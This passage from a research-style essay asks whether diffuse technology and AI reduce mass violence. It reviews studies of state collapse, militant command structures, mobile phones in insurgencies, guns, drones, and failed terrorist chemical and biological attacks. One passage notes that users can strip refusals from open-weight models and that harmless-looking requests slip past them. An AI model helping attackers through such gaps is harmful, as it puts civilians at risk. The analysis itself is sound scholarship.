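Libya's death toll stayed far below a million. Estimates for 2011 range from under 10,000 to about 30,000, and later fighting killed thousands more, in a country of six to seven million people. Syria also had an uprising in 2011, but its government survived with help from Russia and Iran and kept fighting. The United Nations estimates that the war killed more than 306,000 civilians in its first ten years. Syria has about three times Libya's population, which explains only part of the difference. A supporter of the thesis can fairly say that an intact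 state with an air force and foreign backers killed more people than the collapse of the state did in Libya.

The comparison covers only Libya and Syria, though, and NATO bombed Libya's government while Russia bombed in support of Syria's. Libya's collapse also did damage in Mali. Tuareg fighters who had served Gaddafi returned there with his weapons, and in early 2012 they joined a rebellion that took the north.

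### Was Somalia better off without a state?

Somalia had no working central government for well over a decade after its dictatorship fell in January 1991. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare from the dictatorship's last five years with their values in 2000 to 2005. Fourteen had improved, including life expectancy, infant mortality and access to telephones. School enrolment and adult literacy had fallen. Leeson concluded that a sufficiently predatory government can be worse than none, and that customary law and private business had supplied much of what Somalis needed.

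The choice of years matters a great deal because it leaves out the early 1990s, when clan militias fought over the capital and more than 200,000 people died in a famine that the fighting made much worse. The starting point is also unusually low because the dictator Siad Barre was waging war on his own people and had bombed the northern city of Hargeisa in 1988. Health was improving in many poor countries over the same period, and Somalis abroad were sending large sums home.

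Not all of Somalia was stateless, either. Somaliland, in the north, declared independence in 1991, built its own police, courts and parliament, and became the most peaceful part of the country. Conditions in Somalia worsened after the period Leeson studied. Ethiopia invaded at the end of 2006, the Islamist group al-Shabaab took over much of the south, and about 260,000 people died in the famine of 2011, many of them in areas where al-Shabaab had kept out foreign aid.

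Leeson's argument is persuasive about welfare under a bad government. It is much weaker evidence that statelessness prevents mass death, since each of the two famines killed more people than most civil wars.

### Power that a government gives away

Governments can also choose to give power to their regions, as Spain and India have done. The state keeps its army and courts, so this is only loosely comparable to state collapse, but it is relevant to the hope that sharing power peacefully will satisfy people who would otherwise fight.

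In a 2006 paper, the political scientist Dawn Brancati studied how decentralization affected ethnic conflict and separatism in thirty democracies between 1985 and 2000. She argued that regional governments reduce both by giving people control over their own schools, language and taxes. But regional governments also give regional parties offices to win. Those parties gain by stressing what divides their voters from the rest of the country. They may pass laws that favour one group, and they can organise campaigns for secession. Brancati found that decentralization reduced conflict where regional parties were weak and increased it where they were strong.

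The main difficulty with Brancati's study is that strong separatist feeling both produces strong regional parties and pushes governments to decentralize, so the parties may be a symptom of separatism rather than a cause of it. Because she looked only at democracies, her results are also a poor guide to places where the losers of an election can take up arms. Lacina makes the related point that democracies may have smaller civil wars because they can offer rebels a share of power, as India did by loosening its federal system.

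### Would AI weaken states in the same way?

These states lost control because imperial powers left, governments ran out of money, dictators fell or foreign armies arrived, not because their citizens had become more capable. The findings apply to AI only where AI would create similar conditions.

The studies of small and large countries are the least relevant because AI does not change borders. They would matter if software let a province run its own administration cheaply enough to make independence attractive. The province would then face the same risks as any new state.

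The link between income and civil war could even support the thesis. If AI makes poor countries richer, and if poverty causes war by making it easier for rebels to recruit, there should be fewer civil wars. But Fearon and Laitin believe that income matters mainly because richer governments police better. A country could grow richer through AI without its government getting stronger, if the profits went to foreign companies that it could not tax. Income and state strength mostly rose together in the years they studied, so we can learn little about that case from their data.

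Rebels depend on hiding, and a government with enough computers can use AI to find people who could once have stayed hidden. A government that can barely pay its soldiers may not be able to do this, while the rebels need only a laptop and a downloaded model to get AI help. If so, spreading AI would add most to the risk of civil war in the countries where that risk is already highest, and would do little to weaken the great powers whose wars it is meant to prevent.

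Posen's security dilemma is the closest match to the spread of AI. Neighbours can count a militia's guns but cannot see what its software can do, and a model that finds weak points in its owner's defences can also find them in anyone else's. After a state collapses, that uncertainty would give each group another reason to strike first. While police and courts still work, most people don't need to guess what their neighbours can do, so AI seems more likely to make a collapse bloodier than to start one.

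How fast AI capability spreads may matter as much as the final balance of power between governments and small groups. The extra risk of civil war that Fearon and Laitin found in new states was concentrated in their first two years, before anyone had tested the government's strength. Police forces that have a decade to adopt the tools the public is using have a much better chance of keeping up than forces that have a few months.

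## Do armed groups with looser command kill less?

Armed groups are a more direct test than weak states of the idea that flatter hierarchies mean less violence, because states do much besides fighting. Some armed groups resemble small armies with a general staff, while others are scattered cells that share little more than a name. If looser command reduces violence, the scattered groups should do less harm. Whether they do depends on whether we measure casualties per attack, the number of attacks on civilians or the length of the war.

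### What a commander makes possible and what a commander prevents

In *The terrorist's dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that terrorist leaders must give up some secrecy to gain more control over their members. Like other managers, they have to delegate to people whose aims differ from their own. To keep members in line, leaders must give orders, demand reports and punish disobedience, but every message and meeting creates evidence that the police could find. In a review of the book, Marone (2014) notes that Shapiro drew on 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups since 1880, and that al-Qaida even audited its accounts and wrote a vacation policy into employment contracts.

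Suppose a commander runs ten cells and one of them wants to bomb a market. The commander knows the bombing would turn local supporters against the group, and can stop it with a phone call. The commander could also send a bomb-maker from one cell and a driver from another to attack a target that neither cell could reach alone. Command therefore increases the harm a group can do, but also lets someone decide against doing it.

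Leaders' power to stop attacks matters only if members want more violence than leaders do. Abrahms (2015), in *Why Groups Use Terrorism*, gives several reasons to expect that they do. Junior members may hope to win promotion through atrocities, they have fewer resources and so choose easier targets, and they have less experience of how attacks on civilians backfire. Abrahms argues that such attacks make governments less likely to give in. One reader objected that a group would sooner kill a member who defied its leaders than promote him. That is probably true where leaders can find and punish him, but leaders of a loose group lack that control.

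But leaders do not always want restraint. Al-Qaida's leaders ordered the attacks of September 2001, and a chain of command helped them carry out the plan.

### Hierarchy and the harm in each attack

In *Organizing for Resistance*, Heger, Jung and Wong (2012) tested whether hierarchical groups do more harm per attack. They counted the dead and injured in more than 19,000 attacks between 1970 and 2010, using the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers compile from news reports. After controlling for other influences, such as suicide bombing, religious aims, state funding and civilian targets, they found that attacks by hierarchical groups killed or injured 1.93 times as many people as attacks by other groups. With a stricter definition of hierarchy, which covered only nationalist groups, the ratio was 2.87.

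The study's weak point is its measure of hierarchy. Nobody had data on the structure of so many groups, so Heger and colleagues counted a group as hierarchical if it had a single base and provided services such as schools or clinics. Such a group may also have more money and local support, either of which could make its attacks deadlier. The measure also misclassifies some groups. It seems to have counted Peru's Shining Path as non-hierarchical, although Abimael Guzmán ran it with almost total authority until police captured him in 1992. The lower ratio is only weakly significant, and it falls just short of weak significance when al-Qaida and its affiliates are excluded.

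Heger and colleagues also left out the few attacks with more than 1,000 casualties, which accounted for over 15 per cent of all the dead and injured. Leaving them out is reasonable for estimating an average, but they matter most to the question of catastrophe. They included the September 2001 attacks, al-Qaida's bombing of the American embassy in Kenya in 1998 and the Tamil Tigers' bombing of a bank in Colombo in 1996. Both groups had strong central leaderships at the time. Heger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that al-Qaida's attacks succeeded much more often while its leaders could run training camps in Sudan and Afghanistan, and mostly failed when the leaders were missing or in hiding.

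The Basque separatist group ETA illustrates how command can both restrain violence and organize it. In 1961 a single cell launched ETA's first attack without the approval of the others. The attack hurt nobody, but the Spanish dictatorship arrested and tortured more than 100 members and drove another 100 into exile. ETA then spent over a decade splitting into factions, and from 1968 to 1977 it killed about seven people a year. After one faction won control and set up separate offices for finance, intelligence and border crossings, ETA killed an average of 81 people a year from 1978 to 1980. Spain was becoming a democracy in the same years, so the change in structure may explain only part of the rise.

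ETA's leaders could also hold their members back. They often telephoned warnings so that bombs would destroy property without killing anyone, and ETA killed nobody in 1999, during a truce the leaders had declared. Heger and colleagues are mistaken that attacks also stopped in 1993, after the police captured the leadership. The database they used has no records for 1993 because its original compilers lost them, and an ETA bomb killed seven people in Madrid that June.

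### After a leader's death

When a government kills an armed group's leader, it loosens command, so the aftermath should show what happens when that restraint is gone. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2021) compares American drone strikes in Pakistan that killed a leader with strikes that targeted a leader but failed to kill him. This is more reliable than comparing violence before and after a leader's death, because governments often target leaders when a group is becoming more violent. Whether a strike killed its target was largely luck, since in many of the failed strikes the leader had just left the building or survived with wounds. The data cover thirteen groups from 2004 to 2015, with 45 strikes on recognised leaders, 15 of which killed their target.

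Groups that lost a leader carried out more attacks over the next six months than groups whose leader escaped. The increase was statistically significant in three of those months, at 48, 70 and 53 per cent. Groups whose leader escaped averaged about seven attacks a month, so a leader's death led to roughly three to five extra attacks in each of those three months. The number of victims per attack did not clearly change.

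Rigterink thinks the main reason is that new leaders had trouble controlling their members. After a leader's death there were more unclaimed attacks, more fighting among militants and more first attacks by small affiliated groups, a sign of splintering. Attacks on soldiers and claimed attacks also increased, so revenge and a wish to prove that the group was still strong may have played a part too.

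The result depends on how one counts al-Qaida. Rigterink includes attacks by its branches in Iraq, Yemen and North Africa, and the increase came almost entirely from outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. The effect disappears if one counts only the core organisation and its South Asian branch. New leaders may well find it hardest to control distant branches, but the increase could also reflect the course of the wars in Iraq and Yemen. Six months is also a short time, and Rigterink cites other studies which found that killing leaders hastens a group's decline.

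There is more evidence that loose command leads to attacks on civilians. Abrahms and Potter, in *Explaining Terrorism*, found that militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa without centralised leadership were more likely to attack civilians. Stam and Potter (2013) presented the same research in a talk, *Explaining Violence Against Civilians*. They said the sample included over a hundred groups and reported the same pattern where leaders could not get instructions to their members. Abrahms and Potter also describe the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group that turned to terrorism during the uprising that began in 2000. They argue that pressure on its leaders left junior members free to attack civilians, as they had already wanted to.

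*Leadership Matters* (Abrahms and Mierau, 2017) also compared successful and failed strikes, in the Afghan-Pakistani border region and in Israel and the Palestinian territories. After a successful strike, groups shifted their violence from military to civilian targets. Rigterink objects that the study had to treat all the militants in the Afghan-Pakistani region as one group. Drone strikes also became more likely to hit their targets over the years, so a general trend in violence could look like an effect of killing leaders.

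In Rigterink's data, attacks on both civilians and military targets rose after a leader's death, so the data don't show a switch from soldiers to civilians. The civilian category also includes nearly every attack in the dataset, so its rise is almost the same finding as the rise in attacks overall.

### More factions and longer wars

When command breaks down altogether, a rebel movement can split into rival groups, which has some benefits for its enemies. Blair, Horowitz and Potter (2022), in *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown*, found that a group's alliances were more likely to end after it lost its leader, especially if the leader was its founder. Because allied groups tend to be deadlier, losing allies should weaken a group's attacks. But splits also make wars harder to end.

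In a 2006 study of civil wars since the Second World War, the political scientist David Cunningham counted the parties in each war that could keep it going on their own, even if the others signed a peace deal. Wars with more of these parties lasted longer. Extra parties can leave less room for a deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government and a rebel group are dividing a province's revenue and each would accept 40 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent to bargain over. If the rebels split into two factions that each insist on 30 per cent, the three demands add up to 100 per cent, and any higher demand makes a deal impossible. Cunningham also argued that each party finds it harder to judge the strength of several rivals than of one, and that each has a reason to hold out and sign last, when it can demand the most.

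Long wars also give movements more time to split, so the link between splits and long wars may partly run the other way. But splits seem to make wars more violent as well as longer. In a 2012 study of self-determination movements, Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham, Kristin Bakke and Lee Seymour argued that factions fight both the state and each other, the latter for leadership of the cause. The study found that movements with more factions used more violence against the state, fought among themselves more and attacked more civilians of their own ethnic group.

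The political scientist Fotini Christia found in a 2012 book that alliances in such wars seldom last. Each group wants to be on the winning side, but also wants that side to be small enough that it gets a good share of the power. In Afghanistan, the Uzbek commander Abdul Rashid Dostum fought beside Ahmad Shah Massoud in 1992, joined Massoud's rival Gulbuddin Hekmatyar in an assault on Kabul in 1994, and returned to Massoud's side against the Taliban in 1996. A peace agreement among allies does little to keep the peace if they may be enemies within two years.

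Total harm is the number of attacks per month, times the harm per attack, times the length of the war in months. As a rough calculation, suppose looser command raises the number of attacks by half, as in Rigterink's worst months, and cuts the harm per attack by a factor of 1.93, as Heger and colleagues' lower estimate implies. Harm per month then falls by about 22 per cent, but if the war also lasts 29 per cent longer, total harm is about the same. The two estimates come from different groups and methods, and Rigterink found no fall in victims per attack, so even 22 per cent may overstate the reduction.

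### Attackers who have no commander

A lone attacker is the extreme case of loose command, with nobody to order or forbid an attack. The Institute for Economics and Peace, which publishes the Global Terrorism Index, reported in 2025 that lone attackers had carried out 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the previous five years. It counted 52 lone attacks there in 2024, up from 32 in 2023.

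Whether lone attackers kill more people per attack than groups seems to depend on the police. The political scientist Brian Phillips compared terrorist attacks in fifteen developed countries and found that groups were generally deadlier, but lone attackers were deadlier in the United States. He suggested that a capable security service catches conspiracies more easily than individuals because conspirators have to communicate. Where the police are weak, a group still benefits from dividing the work among its members.

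Even the worst lone attacks kill far fewer people than a catastrophe would. In July 2011 Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway with a bomb and firearms. It would take about 13,000 such attacks to kill a million people. Some lone killers without a political cause have killed more by burning or crashing a crowded vehicle. An arsonist killed 192 people on the subway in Daegu, South Korea, in 2003, and a co-pilot killed the 149 others on board when he crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015. By contrast, the paramilitary army that captured El Fasher in 2025 killed tens of thousands.

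So for the worst single events, as for the largest wars, the record favours the thesis.

### Coordination without restraint

Cells obey their leaders partly because the leaders supply money, weapons, training and specialists, and can withhold these from a cell that picks the wrong targets. AI could replace the specialists and do much of the planning. A cell with a capable model on its own computer could study a target, work out a timetable and divide up the tasks without contacting headquarters. The cell would then be harder for the police to find, and its leaders would have less power to veto its attacks.

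In the calculation above, the group with looser command did less harm per month only because its attacks were less effective. If AI made those attacks as effective as a disciplined group's, and nothing replaced the leaders' restraint, the loose group would still attack 50 per cent more often and so do 50 per cent more harm per month than under firm command. This possibility should worry supporters of the thesis most, because their argument relies on disorganised groups being less effective at killing.

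AI companies can build refusals into their models, though users of open-weight models can remove them. A commander may veto an attack to avoid losing supporters or breaking a ceasefire. Those reasons don't apply to a model, which may refuse to help with a bomb, but requests for a driving route or a duty roster look innocent.

AI may also strengthen the leaders. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, reorganised itself into cells, set up an internal security squad and trained its members to resist interrogation. It became more secretive and efficient without losing much control, which seems to contradict Shapiro's dilemma. According to Marone, Shapiro replied that the IRA had adopted a new "organizational technology", and that such innovations are rare among terrorists. Marone doubts they are so rare, and suspects that the choice between secrecy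 and control is less rigid than Shapiro claims.

Software that can check reports, track spending and pass on orders with fewer human messengers might give an armed group the coordination of a hierarchy with less risk of exposure. Its leaders could also control junior members more closely. The group's attacks would probably be deadlier, but its leaders could also call them off. Much therefore depends on whether leaders or cells benefit more from AI. Leaders have more money, but a cell that wants to act on its own needs only one capable model.

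A cell that broke away would still need explosives or guns, so a leader who controls the smuggling route would keep some influence over the cell. Lone attackers have no such leader. They have been limited mainly by their lack of helpers, and AI agents would help them without ever informing on them, quarrelling with them or backing out.

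## What did earlier cheap technologies do to violence?

AI agents are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on armed conflict, but other cheap tools have given small groups abilities that once required an organisation. Mobile phones are the best-studied example. Coverage spread tower by tower during several wars, so researchers could compare places that had a signal with similar places that did not. A phone lets a rebel band coordinate across a mountain range, which used to take an army's radios, but it also lets a villager report the band to the police without leaving home.

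### Phones and fighting in Africa

In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) expected mobile phones to help rebels. Phones make it easier for a rebel leader to stop scattered fighters from shirking and to get them to the right place at the right time. In much of Africa, mobile phones were also the first way to talk over a distance, because landlines had never arrived.

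Pierskalla and Hollenbach divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each 55 kilometres on a side. They checked whether each square had mobile coverage in 2007 and whether the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded deadly organised violence there in 2008. About 37 per cent had coverage, and 3.3 per cent had violence. After they controlled for population, income, mountains, earlier conflict and distance from the capital, a typical square without coverage had about a 1 per cent chance of violence. With coverage, the chance was about 1.5 per cent in their simplest model and nearly 4 per cent in a model that compared squares within the same country.

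Phone companies may build in places that would have become violent anyway, such as a new mining town. To rule this out, Pierskalla and Hollenbach used the quality of each country's business regulation, which affects how far phone networks spread but, they argued, has no other effect on fighting. With this method, they estimated that coverage raised the chance of violence by 18 to 29 percentage points. That is hard to believe when only 3.3 per cent of squares had any violence, so the check adds little. Ackermann, Awaworyi Churchill and Smyth provide better evidence in *Mobile phone coverage and violent conflict*. They followed 32 African countries month by month from 2008 to 2018. The average square had a 0.39 per cent chance of a conflict event in a given month, and coverage raised the chance in the next month by 0.28 percentage points.

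But phones also help news travel. UCDP relies heavily on press reports, and villagers with a signal can call journalists. Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared press-based records with military ones and concluded that better reporting explains at least part of the apparent rise in violence. Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017), repeating the analysis separately for events with different death tolls. If phones only improved reporting, the effect should fade among the deadliest events, which journalists would probably hear about anyway. They saw no sign of this. The African effect is therefore probably real, but smaller than the first estimates.

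### Phones in Iraq and Afghanistan

Military records largely avoid the problem with press reports, because soldiers log attacks on themselves whether or not anyone nearby has a phone. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann used such records to study Iraq in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015). At the start of 2004, fewer than one in ten Iraqis lived in an area with mobile phone coverage. Five years later, the largest phone company had more than 10 million subscribers. They matched 2,416 of that company's towers with about 169,000 insurgent attacks.

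They found that when a district gained about two more towers than usual in a month, it had around 10 per cent fewer attacks the next month. The effect faded after about two months. They also compared attacks around each tower in the 120 days before and after the company switched it on. Attacks fell by about 40 per cent around towers that brought a signal to new areas, but did not fall around towers that only added capacity where phones already worked. If the company had just been good at predicting which areas were about to become calmer, attacks should have fallen around both kinds.

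Attacks also fell in a four-kilometre ring outside the new coverage, so the insurgents had not just moved their attacks nearby. The clearest fall was in attacks with home-made bombs, even though a phone can set one off. Mortar and rocket attacks, which insurgents can launch from a distance, rose in some comparisons. This pattern fits the idea that insurgents feared being seen and reported.

Gonzalez (2022), in *Mobile Phone Access and Insurgent Violence*, used a model of how radio waves travel over hills to predict the signal strength in every square kilometre of Afghanistan in 2012. Gonzalez then compared squares that received just enough signal for a call with squares that fell just short, often because a ridge was in the way. About 4 per cent of the squares just outside coverage had an attack that year, and the rate was about 2 percentage points lower just inside. The drop was larger near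 villages and main roads and in the morning, when people are around to notice someone burying a bomb.

Two things weaken this result. The signal strength at which a phone stops working varies within a known range, and Gonzalez picked the exact cut-off partly by looking for the value at which violence dropped, which made finding a drop more likely. Insurgents may also have moved their bombs to the far side of the ridge, in which case the total number of attacks in Afghanistan stayed the same.

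### Which side gains more?

Insurgents disagreed about phones. In Iraq, they bombed water and electricity systems but spared the phone network, and they threatened companies that were slow to put up masts. The Taliban ordered companies to turn masts off at night so that villagers could not call in tips, and destroyed some masts. Maoist rebels in India also attacked masts.

Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, explain this with a model in which rebels choose how much violence to commit, and then the people living nearby decide whether to inform the government. They inform once the violence is bad enough to be worth the risk of punishment. In a simple version of the model, for a community that favours neither side, the rebels can commit this much violence before people inform:

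limit = (1 − α) × r / γ

Here r is how harshly the rebels punish informers, α is how well phones protect informers from it, and γ is how well the government turns information into control of the area. Phones raise α, which lowers the limit. But they also make attacks easier to organise, so the rebels want to carry out more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 10 and phones raise α from 0 to 0.6. The rebels want to commit 15 units of violence without phones and 25 with them. Against a capable government, with γ at 0.5, phones lower the limit from 20 to 8. If the rebels choose to stay within it, violence falls from 15 to 8. Against a weak government, with γ at 0.1, phones lower the limit from 100 to 40. That is still more than the rebels want to commit, so violence rises from 15 to 25. Against the capable government, nobody needs to make a call, because the rebels hold back to avoid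 provoking one.

The effect of phones therefore depends on which side gains more from them. In Iraq, American troops could act on a tip within hours, while many African governments could not even send a patrol. Shapiro and Siegel warn that their model suits governments that could hold an area if they knew where the rebels were, not a state as weak as Congo's, so it fits the weak African governments in this comparison less well. They also point out that the African study measured whether a place had any violence, while the Iraqi study counted attacks, mostly in places already at war. Phones could therefore bring violence to more places and still make it less intense where it already exists.

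Like phones, AI would help rebels plan and coordinate, but it may help informers less. Phones worked against insurgents when civilians could see their movements and report them, whereas someone planning an attack with a downloaded AI model can do much of the work out of sight. Governments can also tap or switch off a phone network, but a model running on a laptop doesn't need a network.

### Dynamite, Kalashnikovs and Stingers

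In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes technologies that states develop in secret and keep to themselves, such as nuclear weapons, from open ones that anyone can buy, copy and adapt. She argues that terrorists and insurgents rarely use the most advanced weapons available. They choose tools that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and useful for many purposes, and they often combine them in ways the inventors did not expect. Her main historical cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle.

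Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and miners and builders soon used it all over the world. Within two decades, anarchists and Irish republicans were using it to bomb police, politicians and cafés. The attacks terrified governments but killed few people. The historian Richard Bach Jensen counts fewer than 300 people killed by anarchists outside Russia between 1878 and 1914. Armies killed more people than that with explosives on an ordinary day of the First World War.

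The Kalashnikov, which the Soviet army adopted in 1949, did far more damage. It is cheap and tough, and a recruit can learn to use it quickly. Estimates of how many exist range from 70 to 100 million. The economist Phillip Killicoat collected its prices in many countries and found that civil wars were more likely where it was cheaper. War also affects prices, though, so the causation could partly run the other way.

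A change in American law gives a cleaner test. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, but California kept its own. Oeindrila Dube, Arindrajit Dube and Omar García-Ponce compared Mexican towns near the California border with towns near Texas, Arizona and New Mexico, where such guns had become easier to buy. In a 2013 paper they estimated that the change caused about 240 extra deaths a year in the part of Mexico close to the border. In Albania, a whole population got guns at once. In 1997, after fraudulent investment schemes collapsed and ruined many families, crowds looted more than half a million weapons from army depots. About 2,000 people died in the unrest. Smugglers then took many of the guns to Kosovo, where a small guerrilla force was preparing to fight Serbia, and the war that followed killed about 13,000 people.

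In both cases more guns led to more deaths, but the totals stayed far below a million. The death toll of the Afghan war against the Soviet Union came much closer. From 1986 the United States gave the Afghan rebels around 2,000 Stingers, shoulder-fired missiles that let one person shoot down a helicopter. Many people credit the Stinger with driving the Soviet army out, but the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 1999 that Mikhail Gorbachev had decided to leave before the missiles arrived. He also argued that Soviet pilots adapted within months by dropping flares, flying higher and operating at night, the kind of answer that Orwell thought could cancel a simple weapon's advantage.

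The Stinger was also not an open technology in Cronin's sense, because the rebels could not make their own. The CIA later spent tens of millions of dollars buying back unused missiles. Other shoulder-fired missiles did spread, and the US State Department has counted about 40 civilian aircraft hit by them since the 1970s, with more than 800 deaths. The insurgency that came closest to a million battle deaths had weapons, money and training from a superpower, and cheap technology alone would probably not have taken it that far.

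### Drones in the hands of armed groups

Small drones closely fit Cronin's description. Hobbyists and farmers buy them, and an armed group can attach a grenade to one, as Islamic State did during the battle for Mosul, Iraq. General Raymond Thomas, the head of American special forces, later said that on one day the group had about 70 drones in the air and nearly halted the Iraqi advance. The Chinese manufacturer DJI responded by programming its drones not to fly over parts of Iraq and Syria, but skilled users could remove the restriction. American and Iraqi forces jammed the drones, and Islamic State lost the city in July 2017.

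Groups have since gone much further with help from states. The Houthis, who control Yemen's capital and govern most of its people, use drones and missiles based on Iranian designs. From November 2023 they attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea. They killed few sailors, but traffic through the Suez Canal fell by more than half. American warships sometimes fired missiles costing about 2 million dollars at drones costing a few thousand. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces were the core of the alliance that captured El Fasher. Their drones struck Port Sudan, hundreds of kilometres from their territory, in May 2025, and killed more than 70 people in a mosque in El Fasher that September. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, al-Qaida's local branch began dropping explosives from commercial drones in 2023.

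Criminals have adopted drones just as fast. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which found only five in 2020 but 107 the next year and 233 the year after that. In 2023 the cartels carried out 260 in just six months. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly attack drones, although attacks were already rising before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues note that the knowledge that has spread from war zones so far is human skill, not AI. They expect it to make terrorist attacks more likely to succeed, but not more frequent.

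Drones may also have helped a small actor defeat a state. In late 2024 the Syrian rebel group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, which had built its own attack drones, captured Aleppo and then Damascus in less than two weeks. This is probably the best recent support for the claim that cheap technology weakens large hierarchies, although the group then became the new government. The old government might also have fallen to rebels without drones, because its soldiers were badly paid and mostly did not fight, and its allies Russia and Iran were busy elsewhere.

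In late 2021, rebels from Ethiopia's northern region of Tigray were advancing on the capital, and the government stopped them with the help of armed drones from Turkey, Iran and, reportedly, the United Arab Emirates. These were large military aircraft that the rebels could not buy or easily shoot down. The government also cut off phones and the internet in Tigray for most of the war, which denied the rebels a technology cheaper than the drones. Estimates of the war's death toll run as high as 600,000, including many deaths from hunger and disease.

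### Do drones favour attack or defence?

A government that fears its neighbour has a reason to strike first if drones make attack easier, but it can wait more safely if they make defence easier. Easier defence would also bring the world closer to meeting Buterin's condition for safe decentralisation. The war in Ukraine is the main test, and Kempkey and colleagues consider it unsettled whether drones favour attack or defence.

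Evidence that cheap drones help defenders comes from the front line in Ukraine. Both armies watch the ground almost constantly from the air, and drones hit vehicles soon after they move into the open. Kempkey and colleagues note that massed tank attacks now bring ruinous losses. Attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, while defenders can stay hidden. AI speeds up the search for targets. A Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

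Behind the front, drones make attack easier. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and used them to damage bombers at several airbases. No country can guard every airfield, refinery and power station against something that fits in a lorry. Such raids matter more for small groups than attacks at the front do, because small groups often want to do damage rather than hold land. Drones may therefore make a country harder to invade but easier to sabotage.

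Even where drones favour defence, a war can be enormous, as in Ukraine, because armies that can't break through can go on losing people for years. A leader who expected this might never invade, which is the best hope for the thesis that spreading capability makes catastrophic conflict less likely. But Russia invaded before it was clear that the war would go this way, and neither side stopped fighting when it became clear.

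Drones also favour groups that can make them in large numbers. Ukraine's government said the country made about two million in 2024, a scale far beyond that of the cartels' 260 attacks in half a year. A 2026 report from the American research institute RAND, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, suggests that quantity will matter more as uncrewed weapons get cheaper, which favours industrial powers. Even those powers depend on others for parts, and China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russia's drones. A rebel group can buy a hundred drones online, but it would struggle to replace thousands a day.

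### Small weapons and large wars

In the cases with good data, cheap technology had a clearer effect on how often people fought than on how many died in the worst conflicts. Phones raised the chance of violence in areas of Africa where it had been rare, and easier access to guns caused hundreds of extra deaths a year in northern Mexico. None of these tools could kill a million people in a single attack, as an engineered disease might, so these cases cannot settle what malicious people could do with AI.

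Small groups with cheap weapons can still contribute to a catastrophe by provoking a larger actor. In June 1914 a cell of young men killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Serbian officers had helped them get their pistols and small bombs, which were neither new nor expensive. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war, though historians still argue over whether another crisis would have started the First World War anyway.

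Rwanda is a more recent example. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the president's plane with shoulder-fired missiles, killing all 12 people on board. Investigators still disagree about whether the attackers were Tutsi rebels or extremists in the president's own camp. Within hours soldiers, officials and militias began a genocide that killed more than half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days. Many of the killers used machetes. The organisers had already trained militias and prepared lists of targets, and a radio station run by their allies urged people to kill. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that its broadcasts caused about a tenth of participation in the killing.

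The missiles killed 12 people, and an organised hierarchy killed the rest. If AI makes attacks like these easier while large states keep their armies, a small group that could not fight a catastrophic war itself may be able to set one off.

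## Are terrorists using AI to kill on a larger scale?

Terrorists use AI, and some have probably built stronger bombs with its help. But as of late 2026, there is no public record of an attack in which AI let them kill on a scale they could not have reached before. How long that remains true depends on why terrorists have nearly always failed with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on which obstacles AI removes.

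### Aum Shinrikyo and the failures before AI

The most determined terrorist attempt to make biological weapons began in 1990 and came from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that the end of the world was near. The cult had tens of thousands of followers, recruited scientists from good universities and collected hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody fell ill.

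Aum had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. It killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, and thousands more needed treatment after the subway attack. Asahara ordered that attack in haste because he expected the police to raid the cult. Aum had also built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but never got it working properly.

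Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and several colleagues studied the cult and interviewed some of its imprisoned members. In a 2011 report, they concluded that Aum's strict hierarchy made it easier to start the weapons programmes and pay for them, but distorted how members developed and judged them. A flatter group might have noticed its mistakes sooner, though it would have struggled to raise the money.

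Other groups' chemical and biological attacks also killed few people. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Al-Qaida's branch in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the deaths came from the explosions and the gas did very little harm. Its successor, Islamic State, had about 30,000 fighters and taxed more people than live in New York City, yet the mustard gas it made was weak.

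The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, had sent them. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and a panel of scientists later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not settle whether he was responsible. If the FBI was right, the attacker had knowledge, materials and skill that almost no terrorist has. He may not have wanted to kill many people, since the letters included advice to take penicillin.

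Rifles have been far more effective. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax killed. Terrorists who want deaths and publicity have good reason to choose a proven weapon.

This history makes many of the fears after September 2001 look exaggerated, including those that helped the American government argue for invading Iraq. But it contains very few serious attempts. If five groups had each made one, with a one in ten chance of killing thousands, there would still have been a 59 per cent chance that all five failed. The record shows that such weapons were hard to make and use, but it can't show that the risk was tiny, and it is weak evidence about attackers with better advice than Aum had.

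### Boko Haram's AI units

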